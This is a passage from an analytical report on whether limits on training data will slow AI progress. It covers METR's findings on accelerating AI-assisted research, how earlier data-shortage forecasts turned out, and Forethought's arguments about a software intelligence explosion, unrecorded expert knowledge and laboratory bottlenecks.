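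The improvement of Anthropic's models sped up later. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that its AI had been improving about twice as fast as before since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. METR concluded that a large amount of new data might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted. Its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI in research.

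METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders can't see how METR assessed the supply of data.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. A simpler explanation for this timing is that Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI. Neither explanation requires a larger supply of human text.

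The computing Anthropic used also suggests that it didn't need all the world's text. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, according to IT之家. A compute-optimal run of that size uses about 18 trillion tokens, and tenfold overtraining raises this to 58 trillion. Both are well below the 300 trillion tokens that Epoch AI estimates for the effective stock of text.

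### How the forecasts turned out

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of high-quality text at about 11 trillion tokens and expected training sets to reach that size in 2024. Llama 3's training set passed it that year, with 15 trillion tokens, and in 2025 Qwen3's had 36 trillion, more than three times the estimated supply.

The forecast correctly predicted when training sets would reach 11 trillion tokens, but it was wrong that this would be the limit, because filtered web pages turned out to be a much larger source of good text.

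Villalobos and colleagues gave a 20% chance that a shortage of data would slow the growth of training runs by 2040, and there is also no sign of that so far. Epoch AI (2026) still estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, but that figure is an average since 2020 and could hide a recent slowdown, and the forecast has 13 years left.

It is too early to judge the 2022 forecasts of when low-quality text will run out, or the revised forecast of 2028 for the whole effective stock. Disclosed training sets have stopped growing since April 2025, but this isn't conclusive because companies may be keeping larger ones secret.

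Sutskever's prediction was partly right. Reinforcement learning drove much of the progress over the following year, and he had named AI agents, synthetic data and more computing when a model is used as possible successors to pretraining. But OpenAI's record shows pretraining improving faster in 2026 than at any time since GPT-4, so it was wrong to conclude from his remark about one internet that pretraining could improve little further.

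### Would a data shortage stop AI from improving itself?

Forethought considers a more extreme case, a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and improves its own software very quickly while the supply of chips barely grows. It distinguishes three ways data can run short:

- **Quantity:** developers need more of what they already have, such as more encyclopedia articles.
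- **Quality:** they need better demonstrations of the same skills, such as an expert's worked solutions to hard problems.
- **Coverage:** they need examples of skills missing from the data, such as each step in building a financial model when they have only finished ones.

The data-wall argument is mostly about the quantity of data, which Forethought considers unimportant for an intelligence explosion. Forecasts of such an explosion assume continued progress in software, and much of that progress means getting the same capability from less computing power and data. Researchers can also run a million experiments on the same dataset.

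The quality and coverage of training data matter more than its quantity. Demonstrations better than any expert's are harder to produce than copies of expert work, and newly invented techniques have no large human literature for models to learn from. Forethought expects both problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating, because they lengthen every step by about the same proportion.

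Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each later generation takes two-thirds as long as the one before. A constant handicap would make every generation take 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would. A growing handicap would make the first take 1.5 times as long, the second 1.5² times as long, and so on.

| Step | No handicap (months) | Constant handicap | Growing handicap |
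|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 18 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 18 |

Progress still accelerates if the handicap is constant, but not if it grows this fast. Forethought's conclusion therefore depends on data problems not getting worse from one generation to the next. It argues that passing the level of human experts causes a one-time slowdown, and that developers have already come close to that level in many areas without an obvious loss of speed. It thinks data problems are unlikely to make the explosion take more than twice as long.

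Forethought is less confident about the period before the explosion. It says data limits could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but there are few examples of good research judgement.

Forethought also acknowledges that some new methods work well only with more computing power and more data. If software would improve only half as fast without larger training runs, the slowdown could prevent an explosion altogether. Forethought counts this as a limit on computing, not data.

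Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to argue that the effect is probably small. In the example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. The new methods therefore appear 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead ran them at the previous year's scale of 10^25 FLOPs, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result. The gain would then be 2.5 times, and the estimated yearly growth rate in efficiency would fall by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real numbers, which only they have.

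### Tasks that no program can check

Most of the evidence that AI progress has not slowed comes from tests that a program can score, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored this way. Progress could therefore be fast on these tests and much slower in work that depends on human examples.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the tasks in METR's widely cited task-length measure are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing or whether someone has done it well. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: its tasks involve no other agents, and few of them limit resources or penalize mistakes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that models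 are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. The gap between the tests and real work is therefore a reason to doubt the measured speed of progress, but not to think that other abilities have stopped improving.

Much expert knowledge has never been written down, so scanning books and filtering web pages won't recover it. Forethought proposes recording people at work. If 1,000 people in the same job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the recordings would provide about 300 years of experience for training AI.

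Even if those people talked throughout their working hours, the transcripts would total roughly 7 billion tokens, about a two-thousandth of Llama 3's training set. Screen recordings contain much more data, but the plan still depends on future AI learning from about as few examples as people need. Forethought expects that ability to emerge during the software explosion, so the plan doesn't help anyone who doubts that the explosion will happen.

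Many companies may also refuse to share their data, since competitors could benefit from an AI trained on it. Forethought suggests exclusive deals in which the resulting model works only for the company that supplied the data. It guesses that, in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion, though it acknowledges that employees might resist and legal barriers could cause delays.

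Laboratory science has a different problem, because even an AI that perfectly understood the existing literature would have to wait for new results. The Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences industry group, surveyed 300 industry leaders in spring 2026. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and only 1% in the wet lab. All the published shares add up to 89%, which suggests that respondents each chose one main area. If so, the other 99% may still have seen some value in laboratory uses.

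If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, the backlog of untested ideas will grow, even if science is speeding up. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten ideas a month and test eight. With AI it comes up with twenty and tests ten. Its backlog now grows by ten a month instead of two, but it also gets 25% more results. To test all twenty, it would need more equipment, more staff or quicker experiments, and training the AI on more text wouldn't provide these.
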